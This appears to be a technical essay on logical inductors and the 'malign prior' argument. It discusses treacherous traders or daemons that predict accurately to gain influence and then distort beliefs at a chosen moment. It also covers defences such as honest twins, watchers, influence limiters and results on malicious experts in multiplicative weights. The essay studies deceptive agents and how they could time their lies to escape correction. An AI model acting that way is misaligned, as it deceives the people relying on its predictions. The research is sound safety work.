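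There is, however, a similar bound on the prices to which a logical inductor converges. Add to the language a sequence of yes-or-no symbols $b_1, b_2, \dots$ about which the axioms say nothing. They might stand for a stream of observations. For a string of bits $\sigma$, let $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\sigma)$ be the limit, as the days go on, of the price of the sentence "the first bits are $\sigma$". Let $M$ be a universal semimeasure, a mixture like Solomonoff's predictor, whose probabilities may add up to less than one because some of its programs stop producing output. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is a constant $C > 0$ such that, for every finite string $\sigma$,

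$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(\sigma) \;>\; C \cdot M(\sigma).$$

Taking logarithms turns this into a statement about losses:

$$\ln\frac{1}{\mathbb{P}_\infty(\sigma)} \;<\; \ln\frac{1}{M(\sigma)} + \ln\frac{1}{C} .$$

On any sequence of observations, however long, the log loss of the limiting prices is less than $M$'s log loss plus $\ln(1/C)$. If $C$ were one in a million, the extra loss would be less than 13.82. The constant $C$ plays the same role as a hypothesis's starting weight in a mixture.

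But the bound applies to prices after infinitely many days of trading, and doesn't restrict how far the price of the next observation can be from its limiting value on the day somebody uses that price. The theorem also gives no value for $C$, and the criterion sets no minimum for it. A designer could give most of the starting money to a trader that always sells shares in $b_1$ for a tenth of a cent. The market would still be a logical inductor, but the limiting price of $b_1$ would be very low, so $C$ would have to be small.

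The limiting prices do better than $M$ in one respect. For any constant, however large, they give some string more than that constant times $M$'s probability. Garrabrant and colleagues attribute this advantage to the axioms of Peano arithmetic. The limiting prices give a positive probability to all the axioms being true together, whereas under $M$ the probability that every axiom in a list is true must shrink to zero as the list grows.

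We can get an actual number of distortions if we use the algorithm's cap on wealth as well as the criterion. Suppose an honest trader at place $k$ on the list starts with a dollar of its own, before weighting. Whenever the day's theorem costs less than 90 cents, it buys one share for every dollar it has. If each bet settles before the next distortion, each distortion increases its money by at least a tenth. The cap keeps its sure profit below $3 \cdot 2^k - 2$ dollars, so after $m$ distortions

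$$1.1^m \;<\; 3 \cdot 2^k - 1 .$$

This allows a trader at place 10 at most 84 distortions. If the trader bought only one share each time, the limit would be about 30,700.

These limits become much weaker further down the list. If the list is ordered by program length, a 20-bit program is around the millionth place, where the limit for a trader is more than 7 million distortions. By contrast, an accurate 20-bit hypothesis in Solomonoff's mixture limits the total loss to about 13.9, which allows only 131 days with the truth priced at 90 cents.

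The limit counts only distortions that occur while the honest trader has money free to bet, so slow settlement weakens it further. If a bet placed on day $n$ settles on day $n^2$, a trader that buys on day 256 has most of its money tied up until day 65,536. The market could misprice every theorem in between, and the whole period would count as one distortion. Treacherous traders can also wait, so the 84th distortion could come on day 100 or day one billion.

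### Sentences that never settle

The opponent in the proof of provability induction makes money because its shares eventually pay out. But the axioms leave some sentences undecided, and bets on them never settle. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting price of such a sentence lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the price fell towards zero, a trader with one dollar could spend up to 50 cents on a share once the price was below 50 cents, up to 25 cents on another once it was below 25, and so on. The trader would never spend more than its dollar, but it would own more and more shares, each worth a dollar in any plausible world where the sentence is true. Since the criterion counts gains in any plausible world, this trader would exploit the market.

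This proof shows that a rich trader cannot push the price of an undecided sentence all the way to 0 or 1 for good, but it does not rule out a wide range of prices in between. Suppose the trader holds the price at 90 cents. An opponent that sells one share a day collects 90 cents each time, but it owes a dollar per share in the plausible worlds where the sentence is true. Its possible loss grows by 10 cents a day without limit, so its strategy does not count as exploitation. In the algorithm, Budgeter eventually stops it from selling. The rich trader never loses money on the distortion, because no proof ever refutes the sentence.

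For example, some programs run forever although the axioms cannot prove it. "This program halts" is then false, but its price must stay above zero, and the criterion allows it to stay at 90 cents. The user of the market can avoid this problem by asking on day $n$ whether the program halts within $f(n)$ steps, where $f$ can be any computable function, however fast it grows. Anyone can answer that question by running the program for long enough. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of "this program halts within $f(n)$ steps" tends to zero as $n$ grows.

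Beliefs about actions that an agent never takes are harder to protect. In Garrabrant's example, a rich trader uses conditional bets to keep an agent from taking 10 dollars. Each round, the deductive process refutes "the agent takes the 10", so the price of this sentence tends to zero, and so does the price of "the agent takes the 10 and gains nothing". But the agent decides using the second price divided by the first, which is its estimate of the chance that it gains nothing if it takes the 10. This estimate is 90 percent if the prices are 0.1 cents and 0.09 cents, but 1 percent if they are 0.1 cents and 0.001 cents. Provability induction permits either pair, because all of these prices are close to zero.

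Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in mathematics. Before Fermat's last theorem was proved, mathematicians could say sensibly what would follow if it were false. A logical inductor may also have reasonable conditional prices while a proof is still far off. But the price of the claim that the theorem is false tends to zero, and the paper gives no guarantee about prices conditional on that claim.

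Random exploration allows the conditional bets to be settled, but Garrabrant warns that taking bad actions at random could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions. The results of random actions may also be a poor guide to the results of deliberate ones. Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, against an opponent that tries to predict its choice and copy it. When the agent defects at random, the opponent can't predict this and still cooperates, so defecting appears to benefit the agent. The agent learns to defect, and the opponent learns to expect this and defects too. Traders who bet that random defections would benefit the agent were right every time, although deliberate defection leaves it worse off.

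### Gains on paper

Researchers disagree about whether gains in some plausible world should count as exploitation. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* shows that counting them can have strange consequences. For an endless series of yes-or-no questions that the axioms can't answer, there are $2^m$ possible sets of answers to the first $m$ questions, and their prices should add up to a dollar. If we always choose the cheaper answer to the next question, the price of our set of answers falls by at least half at every step.

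Suppose prices never change. A trader can put a dollar into one set of answers, sell it the next day for the same dollar, and move on to another set, until it has tried them all. It never risks more than that dollar, but when it reaches the set of $m$ answers on the cheap path, it gets at least $2^m$ shares, so its possible gains have no limit. It therefore exploits any market with constant prices. The limiting prices of a logical inductor are constant, so a market that used them every day would fail the criterion.

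The post concludes that the criterion seems too strong and suggests two ways to weaken it. One would count unlimited gains only in a set of worlds with positive probability. The other would require the trader's value to grow towards infinity and stay high, whereas this trader's value on the cheap path is usually minus one dollar, with occasional spikes. A commenter sketches an argument that constant prices would fail the second test too, because a trader could buy longer and longer conjunctions along a path, spend half as much on each as on the last, and keep the shares.

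Another proposal is to count only money the trader actually makes. Its supporters cite an unpublished proof that this definition agrees with the original whenever the prices are computable, which the algorithm's prices are.

The argument about theorems doesn't depend on which definition of exploitation is used. An opponent that buys underpriced theorems gets paid in every plausible world, so unlimited gains of this kind are exploitation under all the proposed definitions, while a treacherous trader's finite fortune is not exploitation under any of them. The definitions could differ over undecided sentences, where the buyer with one dollar collects more and more shares but is never paid. If only money already received counted, and the unpublished proof turned out to be wrong, a rich trader might be able to hold the price of an undecided sentence at zero forever.

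## Why a treacherous trader might have an edge: the malign-prior argument

A treacherous trader could do much more damage if it started far ahead of its honest twin. The best-known argument for expecting this lead is in Paul Christiano's essay *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016). The universal prior is the set of starting weights that Solomonoff's predictor gives to programs, and it favours short ones. Christiano argued that this prior is malign, meaning that it favours programs containing agents who predict well in order to gain influence.

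### Agents inside short programs

A short program can produce a complicated world. In Conway's Game of Life, a few rules about which squares of a grid are filled at each step can produce very rich patterns. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, thinks it quite likely that agents with preferences would appear somewhere in such a universe. The program doesn't have to describe these agents, only the laws of their world and a rule for reading a string of symbols out of it.

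Some of the inhabitants may want influence beyond their own world. Christiano retold this part as a story in the comments under *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* (2021), a critical post. In the story, a very old civilisation discovers that its physics fits into a tiny program. It suspects that somebody elsewhere is running that program as one hypothesis among many, and it uses a small part of its resources to influence that person's predictions. It does not have to care much about the project. If it holds a lottery with a 1 percent chance of going ahead, its weight falls by a factor of 100, equivalent to about 7 extra bits of program length.

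The civilisation has to predict well to gain weight, so it simulates the histories of many other civilisations to learn who would use such a predictor, for which decisions and with what data. It then writes out the data it expects those users to see, putting it where a simple program would be most likely to read it.

These agents may have an advantage over an honest hypothesis because the honest hypothesis has to specify where the data comes from. To predict what a camera on Earth records, an honest program needs the laws of physics and directions to that camera. The universal prior gives no special status to cameras, so the data might as well come from the inside of a star or from a dust cloud, as Cole Wyeth (2025) notes in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. The agents don't need most of these directions because they consider only places where somebody is making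 an important decision.

Suppose the honest program needs 20 bits for the laws of physics and 40 for the directions. Christiano thought it plausible that programs with influence-seeking agents start with more than a billionth of the weight, leaving aside programs that do nothing interesting. A billionth corresponds to about 30 bits. If the agents have a one in a thousand chance of choosing to imitate this particular camera, that adds about 10 bits. They then need 40 bits against the honest program's 60, so they start ahead by about a million to one. With the daily probabilities from the earlier two-trader example, the predictor would give the truth a probability of 0.02 or less for three days, and about 0.5 on the fourth.

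The agents can choose which days those are. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes people who ask a predictor what a person in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. The predictor receives the real answer only when the year is over, so anyone who acts on the prediction before then cannot check whether it is false.

### Disputed steps

In the post under which Christiano told his story, a critic questions whether the inhabitants of the simulated world could deliberately influence anything outside it. A program's rules for running its world are separate from its rules for writing output, and the inhabitants can observe only their world. For a machine with 80 output instructions, each of which might write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing, there are about $10^{38}$ possible sets of output rules. The critic argues that the inhabitants have no evidence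 about which set is real, so intelligence and effort give them no advantage over blind guessing. Attempting a treacherous turn would also be close to suicide, because whoever is running the programs would stop running one that had failed.

Christiano replied that an ordinary camera faces the same odds or worse. If physics were the Game of Life, the data on a hard disk would be an arbitrary-looking pattern of squares moving across the grid, and a program would need many extra instructions to find and follow it. Inhabitants who understood their physics could write their message where a much shorter instruction would find it, for example in the arrangement of star-sized clumps of matter. They could use many such places at once, so they wouldn't need to know the output rule as long as they covered more of the likely rules than the camera does. This is the right comparison because only relative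 weights matter, but neither Christiano nor the critic calculated it.

Another objection is that the agents could not simulate the people they are able to influence. They could influence Solomonoff's predictor, but no program can carry out its calculation in full, so no agent inside a program can simulate somebody who does. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), nostalgebraist considers people who use a practical substitute. Such people would want answers quickly, so their predictor would give little weight to a program that has to simulate whole galaxies first. The agents could therefore simulate these people but not influence them.

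A commenter answers that an adviser can manipulate a government without building a copy of it. An adviser who is one of ten experts can guess which signals the officials use to decide whom to trust, and what the other nine are bad at. But the commenter accepts part of the objection. A predictor that made the best possible use of its computing time should have no problem with treacherous agents, because they could not predict better than the other hypotheses. The predictors people actually build fall short of that.

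Wyeth used to reject Christiano's argument and now accepts part of it. Solomonoff's predictor assigns too low a probability to running on a computer inside the world it predicts, and so to getting its data from a robot's sensors. Wyeth thinks this mistake gives the agents a chance to influence its predictions. But their world must also be simple, life must evolve in it fairly early, and the resulting civilisation must have enormous computing power and care strongly about other universes. Important moments that pass without interference are also evidence against the hypothesis that agents will interfere. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

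In the comments under Wyeth's post, one commenter trusts a version of Solomonoff's predictor with limits on program length and running time, because the fixed bound on its total error still holds. Another replies that agents with goals would also stay well within that bound, since they predict accurately almost all the time and can choose when to be wrong. The second commenter offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining how such bounds could rule these agents out.

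Opinions also differ on how much of the argument depends on Solomonoff's particular weights. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, holds that a more general argument can replace the part about those weights. *Malign Prior Arguments*, a LessWrong reading list that Abram Demski edited in February 2026, includes a 2022 reply by Charlie Steiner titled "The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal."

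### From hypotheses to traders

A trader must finish its orders for day $n$ within a polynomial number of steps. Suppose a simulated world needs $10^{30}$ steps before anybody in it can think about markets. A trader limited to $n^3$ steps reaches that point on day 10 billion, after 27 million years, while one limited to $n^{10}$ steps reaches it on day 1,000. The list contains both, so the time limit delays such traders but does not exclude them.

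The same limit affects honest traders. One of Wyeth's commenters points out that a time limit would usually rule out our universe as a hypothesis, because it is "insanely compute inefficient". The successful programs would then use shortcuts instead of simulating physics from the beginning. Some of those shortcuts might still be agents with goals, but someone would have to show that an agent is a short or fast way to predict, and the argument about evolving life doesn't show that.

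In a market on mathematics, the agents also lose the advantage they had over the camera. An honest trader with a fast method for recognising prime numbers doesn't need instructions for locating a sensor, because it specifies the sentences it is betting on in its orders, and published proofs settle the bets. The advantage could return if the market also took bets on a stream of observations.

On the other hand, agents inside a trader's program could learn more about their situation than those in Christiano's story, who never find out whether their plan is working. The program receives all earlier prices, which include the effects of its own orders. If it passes these prices on to the agents, which takes some extra code, they can work out that they are trading and how much their money moves prices.

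The starting stakes make the largest difference. If programs are ordered by length, the 40-bit program from the earlier example comes roughly trillionth. In Solomonoff's mixture it starts with about a trillionth of the weight. In the logical inductor's algorithm it would start with $2^{-k}$ of the weight, where $k$ is a trillion, and since trader $k$ places no orders before day $k$, it would not trade for about 3 billion years. With this order, agents that evolve in simulated worlds are no practical threat. But a designer who wanted useful predictions within a lifetime would have to bring in sophisticated traders much sooner, including any treacherous ones.

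### The honest twin

An obvious objection is that every treacherous trader has an honest counterpart on the list, which trades the same way but never turns treacherous. If the turn is only an added instruction, the honest trader's program is shorter, so it starts with more money when traders are ordered by program length.

The handicap can be large even in a Bayesian mixture. Specifying an arbitrary date within the first million days takes about 20 bits, so a hypothesis that predicts accurately until that date and then starts predicting falsely has about a millionth of the weight of an otherwise identical hypothesis that stays accurate. There is one such treacherous hypothesis for every date, and together they may have nearly as much weight as the accurate one, but only a millionth of them switch on any one day. The others are still predicting accurately or have already switched and lost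 their weight.

An agent can avoid this handicap by working out for itself which day matters and turning then, so its program needs no date. Deleting a line would not make such a program honest, because the same deliberation produces both its accurate bets and its false ones. The agent bets accurately at first to earn money that it can later spend to distort beliefs.

An honest program that makes the same accurate bets still exists, but it may be longer. Suppose the agent's program contains only a small simulated world whose inhabitants have developed a large body of mathematics over thousands of simulated years. An honest program could contain that mathematics directly, which might take millions of bits. It could also run the same world with extra code to keep the inhabitants honest, for example by hiding from them that anyone uses the prices. Either way, it is longer than the agent's program.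 Supervising the inhabitants also takes time, so if the agent's program uses nearly all its allowed steps, the honest version needs a higher time limit and therefore another place on the list.

The algorithm's weights greatly magnify such differences. Suppose the agent is at place 1,000 and its honest twin, which needs 3 more bits, is at about place 8,000. The agent would start with 8 times its twin's weight in Solomonoff's mixture, but in the algorithm it starts with $2^{7000}$ times as much money and begins trading 19 years earlier. If the agent's program is instead 3 bits longer, the twin has this lead. Gentler weights would reduce the lead but still favour the shorter program.

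### Knowledge that stays inside a trader

The inductor might learn what the treacherous trader knows instead of waiting for an honest twin. Jessica Taylor explored this idea in *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, the post in which one agent accepts another's treacherous rocket design. Taylor finds it odd that the first agent cannot see what the second knows, because the first agent is simulating the second and so computes every step of its thinking.

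Traders have the same kind of private knowledge. Suppose a trader finds two factors of an enormous number and buys shares in "this number is not prime". The price rises, but the factors stay in the trader's working memory. If the inductor published them, anybody could check them by multiplying. The trader could then never profit from betting that the number is prime, and it couldn't keep the price of that false claim high, because every honest trader could sell it without risk.

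Taylor suggests that somebody might design an algorithm that takes account of every logical fact computed while it runs, so that no part of it has information that the whole lacks. She adds that this could fail if simulating agents with different values is the most efficient way to discover certain facts, even facts unrelated to those agents, and there is no direct way to learn from the agents' thoughts. She notes that the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, would then fail, because some knowledge would be easier to obtain for agents with particular values.

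The replies are mostly about computing time. One commenter imagines an agent that can solve a problem in $n^2$ steps using a method it only partly understands, but would otherwise need $2^n$. For $n = 50$, that is 2,500 steps against about a quadrillion. The fast method may have a small bias in an unknown direction, and the commenter thinks it would make sense to treat it as a hostile agent that knows something useful. Another commenter suspects that the agent's reasons for trusting the method would also let it learn the facts behind the method. Someone answered that learning those facts might take just as unreasonably long. Another suggestion is that extracting the traders' knowledge is probably possible but conflicts with making the inductor run efficiently.

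A record of a trader's every step might also be of little use. It would prove that a certain program, given certain inputs, ordered 40 shares. But a reader might have to interpret thousands of intermediate results to understand why those shares are worth buying.

### Small circuits and short programs

In *Open question*, Christiano asks whether the honest twin can win if we select for efficient computation instead of short programs. Specifically, he asks whether the smallest boolean circuit that solves a problem can contain a daemon, an agent with goals of its own. A boolean circuit is a network of gates, each performing one operation such as "and" or "not", so the number of gates measures the total computation.

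He suspects it can't. A daemon has to work out the answer to "Should I predict well?" before it predicts. A circuit that skips this step and simply predicts well needs fewer gates, and it has no step where the answer could come out "no". More generally, if the daemon solves the problem, it contains the computation that does so, and a smaller circuit could run just that computation.

The same reasoning does not work when we select for short programs. "Simulate this world for a billion years and copy what its inhabitants write" is a short program that needs an immense amount of computation. A program that used the inhabitants' method directly would avoid nearly all of that computation, but it might be longer. Christiano is therefore fairly convinced that daemons are a problem for Solomonoff's predictor, which ignores running time, and suspects that they would not be a problem if we selected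 only for speed.

A logical inductor falls between these cases. Its time limits exclude the slowest programs, but a trader gains no extra stake by finishing early. A designer could put fast traders nearer the front of the list. If Christiano's suspicion is right, this would tend to put honest twins ahead of agents that deliberate about when to turn treacherous.

Proving it is difficult, partly because someone could use cryptography to obfuscate a daemon so that no efficient procedure could turn its circuit into a smaller honest one. This rules out a proof that constructs the honest circuit from the daemon. A logical inductor does not need such a procedure, because its list contains every efficient trader, whether or not anyone can find it. But the honest counterpart must still appear early enough in the list to have money when the treacherous trader starts distorting beliefs.

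Goals may also save computation. One reader of Christiano's question considered the smallest circuit that would match humans at maximising descendants in some range of environments. It would probably pursue useful subgoals directly, such as eating tasty food and making friends, because working out their value each time would take more gates. In a new environment it would keep pursuing them, even if they no longer led to descendants. A trader of this kind could go badly wrong when the questions changed, but it wouldn't be waiting for a profitable moment to do so. A later review of Christiano's post credits it with prompting research that offers a promising framework for showing that minimal circuits are not always free of daemons.

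### Defences and their price

Taylor soon became less hopeful. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons*, she published her post on ideal agents on 11 February 2017 and another on 23 February, arguing that maximally efficient agents will probably need an "immune system" against daemons. She now thought that ideal agents could learn directly from their parts only some of the time. When they couldn't, even the most efficient agent would contain daemons and spend some of its resources controlling them.

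She compares the problem to cancer in whales. Cancer can take over a whale, but a whale made of cancer can't find food. Any animal that lives as whales do needs defences against cancer, so maintaining those defences doesn't put whales at a disadvantage against competitors. In the same way, daemons that took over an agent would need protection against daemons of their own.

The overhead could still be high if every part of the agent needs protection from its own parts. Taylor imagined a society in which the world spends 10 percent more on security against nations, each nation spends 10 percent more on security against its cities, and so on down to the parts of a cell. If each increase multiplies the total by 1.1, ten levels multiply security spending by 2.6, and thirty levels multiply it by 17. She was unsure how realistic this picture is. One commenter doubted that a well-built mind would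 develop sophisticated daemons at all, since the human visual system never seems to attempt a takeover. Another thought the extra overhead probably wouldn't be fatal in practice but would rule out any proof that a safe agent can be as efficient as an unsafe one.

In a logical inductor, traders that foresee a turn and save their money for it can provide such a defence. If the treacherous trader uses $n^3$ steps on day $n$, a trader watching it with a limit of $n^4$ steps can run the treacherous trader's program about a thousand times on day 1,000. But the watcher's program contains the treacherous trader's program as well as its own instructions, so it will usually be longer. If traders are ordered by program length, watchers then start later and with less money than the traders they watch.

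### Credit for past bets

Even without treachery, a new trader with an excellent method may need years to earn enough money to affect prices. One shortcut discussed on LessWrong is to give new traders money according to how well they would have done had they traded earlier. An ideal logical inductor would judge them only by their future trades, but a reasoner with little time may not be able to wait for those trades.

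The risk is that a trader's program can contain the answers. Suppose the market priced 20 yes-or-no questions at 50 cents each, and all of them have since settled. A new trader whose program includes a table of the 20 answers would have doubled its money every time, turning one dollar into about a million. A designer who credited it with those winnings would be giving a fortune to a trader with no skill.

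A Bayesian mixture can add a hypothesis late without this problem, because the table takes 20 bits to write down. That divides the hypothesis's starting weight by about a million, which cancels the imaginary winnings. The algorithm's steeper weights would more than cancel them. The danger comes from rewarding past performance without penalizing program length, or from letting somebody search through many programs and submit only the one that fits best.

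Such a payment would also weaken the protection that honest twins provide. A trader that earned its money in real markets usually had a method that keeps working, and its twin can use that method to bet against the falsehood. But if we remove the turn from the program with the table, the remaining program has no method for answering question 21. It has as much money as the treacherous version but no basis for betting against it.

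Checking where a new trader came from would help. In a related discussion about estimating probabilities from a list of arguments, a commenter worried that somebody might select the arguments to push the estimate in a particular direction. One remedy was to generate the arguments with an apparently random process. The commenter preferred an estimator that also takes into account how the list was produced, and expected this to help a good deal but never to be perfect.

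### A fault in the prior

In a 2021 discussion with Demski, John Wentworth argued that it is a mistake to blame the agent inside the predictor. He gave the example of Dr Nefarious, who wants to manipulate a predictor and knows that somebody will ask it what he will do. If the answer depends on what he will do, he can influence it by choosing his actions. If it doesn't, the answer is useless as a prediction. Removing agents from the predictor wouldn't help, because nobody has specified what a good answer would be.

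Wentworth also described a bargain between an agent inside the predictor and one outside it. The outside agent produces a specific string of data, the inside agent predicts it perfectly and gains weight, and in return the inside agent distorts a later prediction. In a market, this would give a treacherous trader an income that its honest twin might not share, since the outside agent could stop producing the data if it expected the trader to stay honest. The bargain can't be made with theorems, because nobody controls whether they are true, but a market that also priced observations would be exposed to it. Wentworth argues that such cases show that people have chosen the wrong prior, data or objective, and that correcting the choice would remove the reason for the agent's success.

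Demski agreed that the prior is at fault but thought the inner agents still deserved separate study. People usually judge a prior by whether its average error is low or its mistakes become rare. A treacherous hypothesis can do well on both counts and still make a rare error with catastrophic results. Demski observed that people who think about such errors end up thinking about agents inside the prior, since an agent could make a rare error coincide with an important decision.

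Correcting a logical inductor's prior would mean changing the order of its list of traders or their weights, and the logical induction criterion provides no guidance on how to choose either.

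## The best attack and the provable defences in other learning systems

A designer who can't find the right prior might instead limit what a treacherous trader can do with its wealth. Researchers have proved such limits for simpler learning systems, in which a forecaster combines the advice of several experts, some of whom may be hostile. They have also tested the assumption that a treacherous trader does best to bet accurately for a long time before it starts distorting beliefs.

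### Lying at once or waiting

The multiplicative weights rule is a common way to combine experts. In each round, every expert answers a question with 1 for yes or 0 for no, and the forecaster predicts the weighted average of the answers. When the correct answer arrives, the forecaster multiplies the weight of each expert that was wrong by a fixed factor $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. If $\epsilon$ is 1/2, each mistake halves an expert's weight, and a Bayesian mixture would change its weights in the same way if every hypothesis gave its own answer a probability of two thirds.

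Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert*, study this rule with two experts that start with equal weight. The honest expert is right with probability $\mu$ in every round. The malicious expert always knows the correct answer and chooses whether to give it or to lie. The forecaster's loss is the distance between its prediction and the answer, so a prediction of 0.8 costs 0.2 if the answer is yes. If $w$ is the malicious expert's fraction of the total weight, there are four possible cases:

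| | Honest expert right | Honest expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious expert lies | Loss of $w$; $w$ falls | Loss of 1; $w$ stays the same |
| Malicious expert tells the truth | No loss; $w$ stays the same | Loss of $1-w$; $w$ rises |

The malicious expert gains influence only by giving the correct answer when the honest expert is wrong, which also reduces the forecaster's loss.

Etesami and colleagues prove that if the malicious expert must fix its plan for all $N$ rounds in advance, lying in every round is almost as harmful as the best possible plan. The best plan's loss divided by the constant liar's loss is $1 + O(\sqrt{\ln N / N})$, which approaches 1 as $N$ grows. Both losses are about $(1-\mu)N$, which is the loss the honest expert's own mistakes would cause. If $\epsilon$ is 1/2, constant lying adds at most $1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/9 + \cdots \approx 1.26$ to that loss, because the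 liar loses influence whenever the honest expert contradicts it.

Etesami and colleagues conclude that the rule is not very robust, because a naive liar can do nearly as much damage as a clever one. But over a long run, neither does much damage per round, so a forecaster who cares only about averages could find the theorem reassuring.

Over a few rounds, some truth-telling helps the attacker a little. If the honest expert is right 80 percent of the time, Etesami and colleagues suggest repeating a cycle of one lie and four truths for the first half of the rounds, then lying throughout the second half. In simulations of 10 to 26 rounds, such plans came close to the best fixed plan and sometimes matched it.

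A malicious expert that can react to the honest expert's mistakes does better. *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) analyses an attack that repeats a cycle. Suppose $\mu$ is 0.8, $\epsilon$ is 1/2, and the malicious expert starts with half the weight. It lies until the honest expert contradicts it. The forecaster then loses 1/2, and the malicious expert's share falls to 1/3. The malicious expert now tells the truth until the honest expert makes a mistake. The forecaster loses 2/3 in that round instead of 1, and the malicious expert's share returns to 1/2.

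Each cycle adds 1/2 to the forecaster's loss and saves 1/3, for a net harm of 1/6. A cycle takes 6.25 rounds on average, so the average loss rises from 0.20 to about 0.227 per round. In general, if the expert lies when its share is $\rho$ and a contradicted lie reduces that share to $g(\rho)$, the long-run average loss is

$$1-\mu+\mu(1-\mu)\big(\rho-g(\rho)\big).$$

Bayraktar and colleagues also prove that no strategy can raise the long-run average above $1-\mu^2$, or 0.36 in this example. The best strategy can be complicated, but Etesami and colleagues show that a computer can find it in $O(N^3)$ steps. The calculation is manageable because the malicious expert's share depends only on the difference between the number of times each expert alone has been right.

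This attacker never builds up a large reserve, because it lies again after regaining one step of influence. A harsher penalty for mistakes makes this cycle more effective. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the average loss rises to about 0.278, because the attacker's share is much larger when it lies than when it tells the truth.

Bayraktar and colleagues therefore make the penalty gentler over time. In round $t$, the forecaster multiplies the weight of a wrong expert by $e^{-\sqrt{8\ln 2/t}}$, which is 0.79 in round 100 and 0.977 in round 10,000. Under this rule, no attacker can keep the long-run average loss above $1-\mu$. The forecaster's total loss exceeds the honest expert's by at most

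$$2\sqrt{\tfrac{N}{2}\ln 2}+\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 2}{8}},$$

or about 118 over 10,000 rounds.

Gentle penalties also let an expert that starts lying late keep its influence for longer. Suppose a malicious expert with ten times the honest expert's weight starts lying in round 10,000. It takes about 98 contradicted lies to bring its weight down to the honest expert's. If each mistake halved its weight, four would be enough.

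All these results count every round equally. The following example shows what can happen when one round matters more. There are ten rounds, the honest expert is wrong in rounds 3 and 6, and $\epsilon$ is again 1/2.

| | Total loss if all rounds count equally | Total loss if round 10 counts 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| Honest expert alone | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Malicious expert lies in every round | 3.26 | 4.02 |
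| Malicious expert lies only in round 10 | 1.63 | 80.83 |

If all rounds count equally, the patient attacker leaves the forecaster better off than it would be without the attacker, because the attacker corrects both of the honest expert's mistakes before it lies. If round 10 counts as much as 100 ordinary rounds, the patient attacker does about 20 times as much harm as the constant liar. Waiting does more harm than constant lying once the last round counts for slightly more than three ordinary rounds.

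The longer the attacker tells the truth, the more loss it spares the forecaster. Over 1,000 rounds in which the honest expert made 200 mistakes, it would spare the forecaster almost 200 units, so the final round would have to count about 200 times as much to compensate. But an attacker that knows the date doesn't have to wait that long. If it starts with half the weight, it has more than 99 percent after correcting seven mistakes, which takes about 35 rounds at that rate.

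The best time to lie also depends on how the forecaster measures loss. According to Etesami and colleagues, earlier work on logarithmic loss found that even an adaptive attacker does best to lie in every round, because the immediate damage far outweighs the lost credibility. An attacker that doesn't know the answers can't lie reliably, and Etesami and colleagues show that its best strategy against an arbitrary sequence of questions is to guess at random.

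A treacherous trader in a logical inductor loses less by waiting, because idle money keeps its value. But it too gains from waiting only if some later price will matter much more than the ones it could distort today.

### Influence in proportion to reputation

Resnick and Sami (2007), in *The influence limiter*, designed a defence for recommender systems, which use some people's ratings to predict what others will like. An attacker can open many fake accounts, or shills, to promote a product. The influence limiter restricts how far each rater can move a prediction, based on the reputation the rater has earned through past accuracy.

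A simple version shows how this works. Suppose the current prediction is $q$, and a rater with reputation $R$ proposes to change it to $r$. The system moves the prediction a fraction $s=\min(1,R)$ of the way:

$$q' = q+s(r-q).$$

Once the outcome $o$ is known (1 if the event happened and 0 if not), the rater's reputation becomes

$$R' = R+s\big[(q-o)^2-(r-o)^2\big].$$

For example, if the prediction is 0.5 and a rater with reputation 0.1 proposes 0.9, the system moves the prediction to 0.54. The rater's reputation then rises to 0.124 if the event happens and falls to 0.044 if it doesn't.

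A proposal can increase the squared error by at most 1, and the system multiplies that increase by at most the rater's reputation $R$, so reputation never falls below zero. Because squared error curves upwards, moving a fraction of the way towards a bad proposal does at most that fraction of the harm of moving all the way. The total harm a rater does, minus the good, therefore can't exceed its starting reputation. If an attacker opens 1,000 accounts that each start with 0.00001, their total net harm is at most 0.01, which is the squared error of a single forecast of 0.9 for something that happens.

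But this limit lets a rater do harm if it has done enough good earlier. Suppose a rater starts with a reputation of 0.001 and keeps proposing 0.9 for events that happen, when the system would otherwise have predicted 0.5. After 33 successes, its reputation is 1.21 and it can set the prediction to any value. Each further success adds 0.24. After 100 more successes, it has enough reputation to set the probability of an event that happens to zero on 33 days. Measured by squared error, users are no worse off overall, unless one of those days matters more than the others.

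An honest twin gives less protection here than in the Kelly market, because the limiter rewards a rater only for improving on the current prediction. If the treacherous rater always goes first and the twin then makes the same proposal, the twin has less and less left to improve. When both start with a reputation of 0.001 in this example, the twin's reputation stops at about 0.31. If the treacherous rater then sets the probability of a true event to zero, the twin can raise it only to 0.28. In the Kelly market, the twin would have earned as much as the treacherous trader, and the price would have been 0.45. Taking the raters in random order would remove the systematic advantage of going first.

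The limiter reduces the early influence of honest newcomers, because the system has to start everyone with less reputation when an attacker can open more accounts. In the example, each tenfold cut in starting reputation adds about 11 successful proposals before a rater has full influence. Resnick and Sami later proved that some loss of this kind is unavoidable, according to a summary published by IGERT, an American programme for training doctoral students. Any recommender that is robust against $n$ shills must, in the worst case, discard about $\log n$ of information from each genuine rater.

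In the logical inductor's algorithm, a trader's starting stake already acts as a starting reputation, but the stakes shrink much faster from one trader to the next than the limiter would require. A designer could instead give trader $k$ a starting reputation of $1/k^2$, which would keep the total finite. Trader 1,000 would then need 65 successes like those in the example to gain full influence, compared with about 3,200 if it started with $2^{-999}$, its stake in the original algorithm. During those early rounds, the market would make little use of an accurate trader's knowledge, because the trader's bets would hardly move prices.

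Replacing Budgeter with the limiter would also stop a trader with almost no money from immediately correcting the price of a proved sentence, as the cap on trade size would. The designer would need a new proof that no efficient trader can exploit the market. Reputation can only change when sentences settle, so a trader would not lose reputation for distorting the price of an undecidable sentence.

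### Asking when the models disagree

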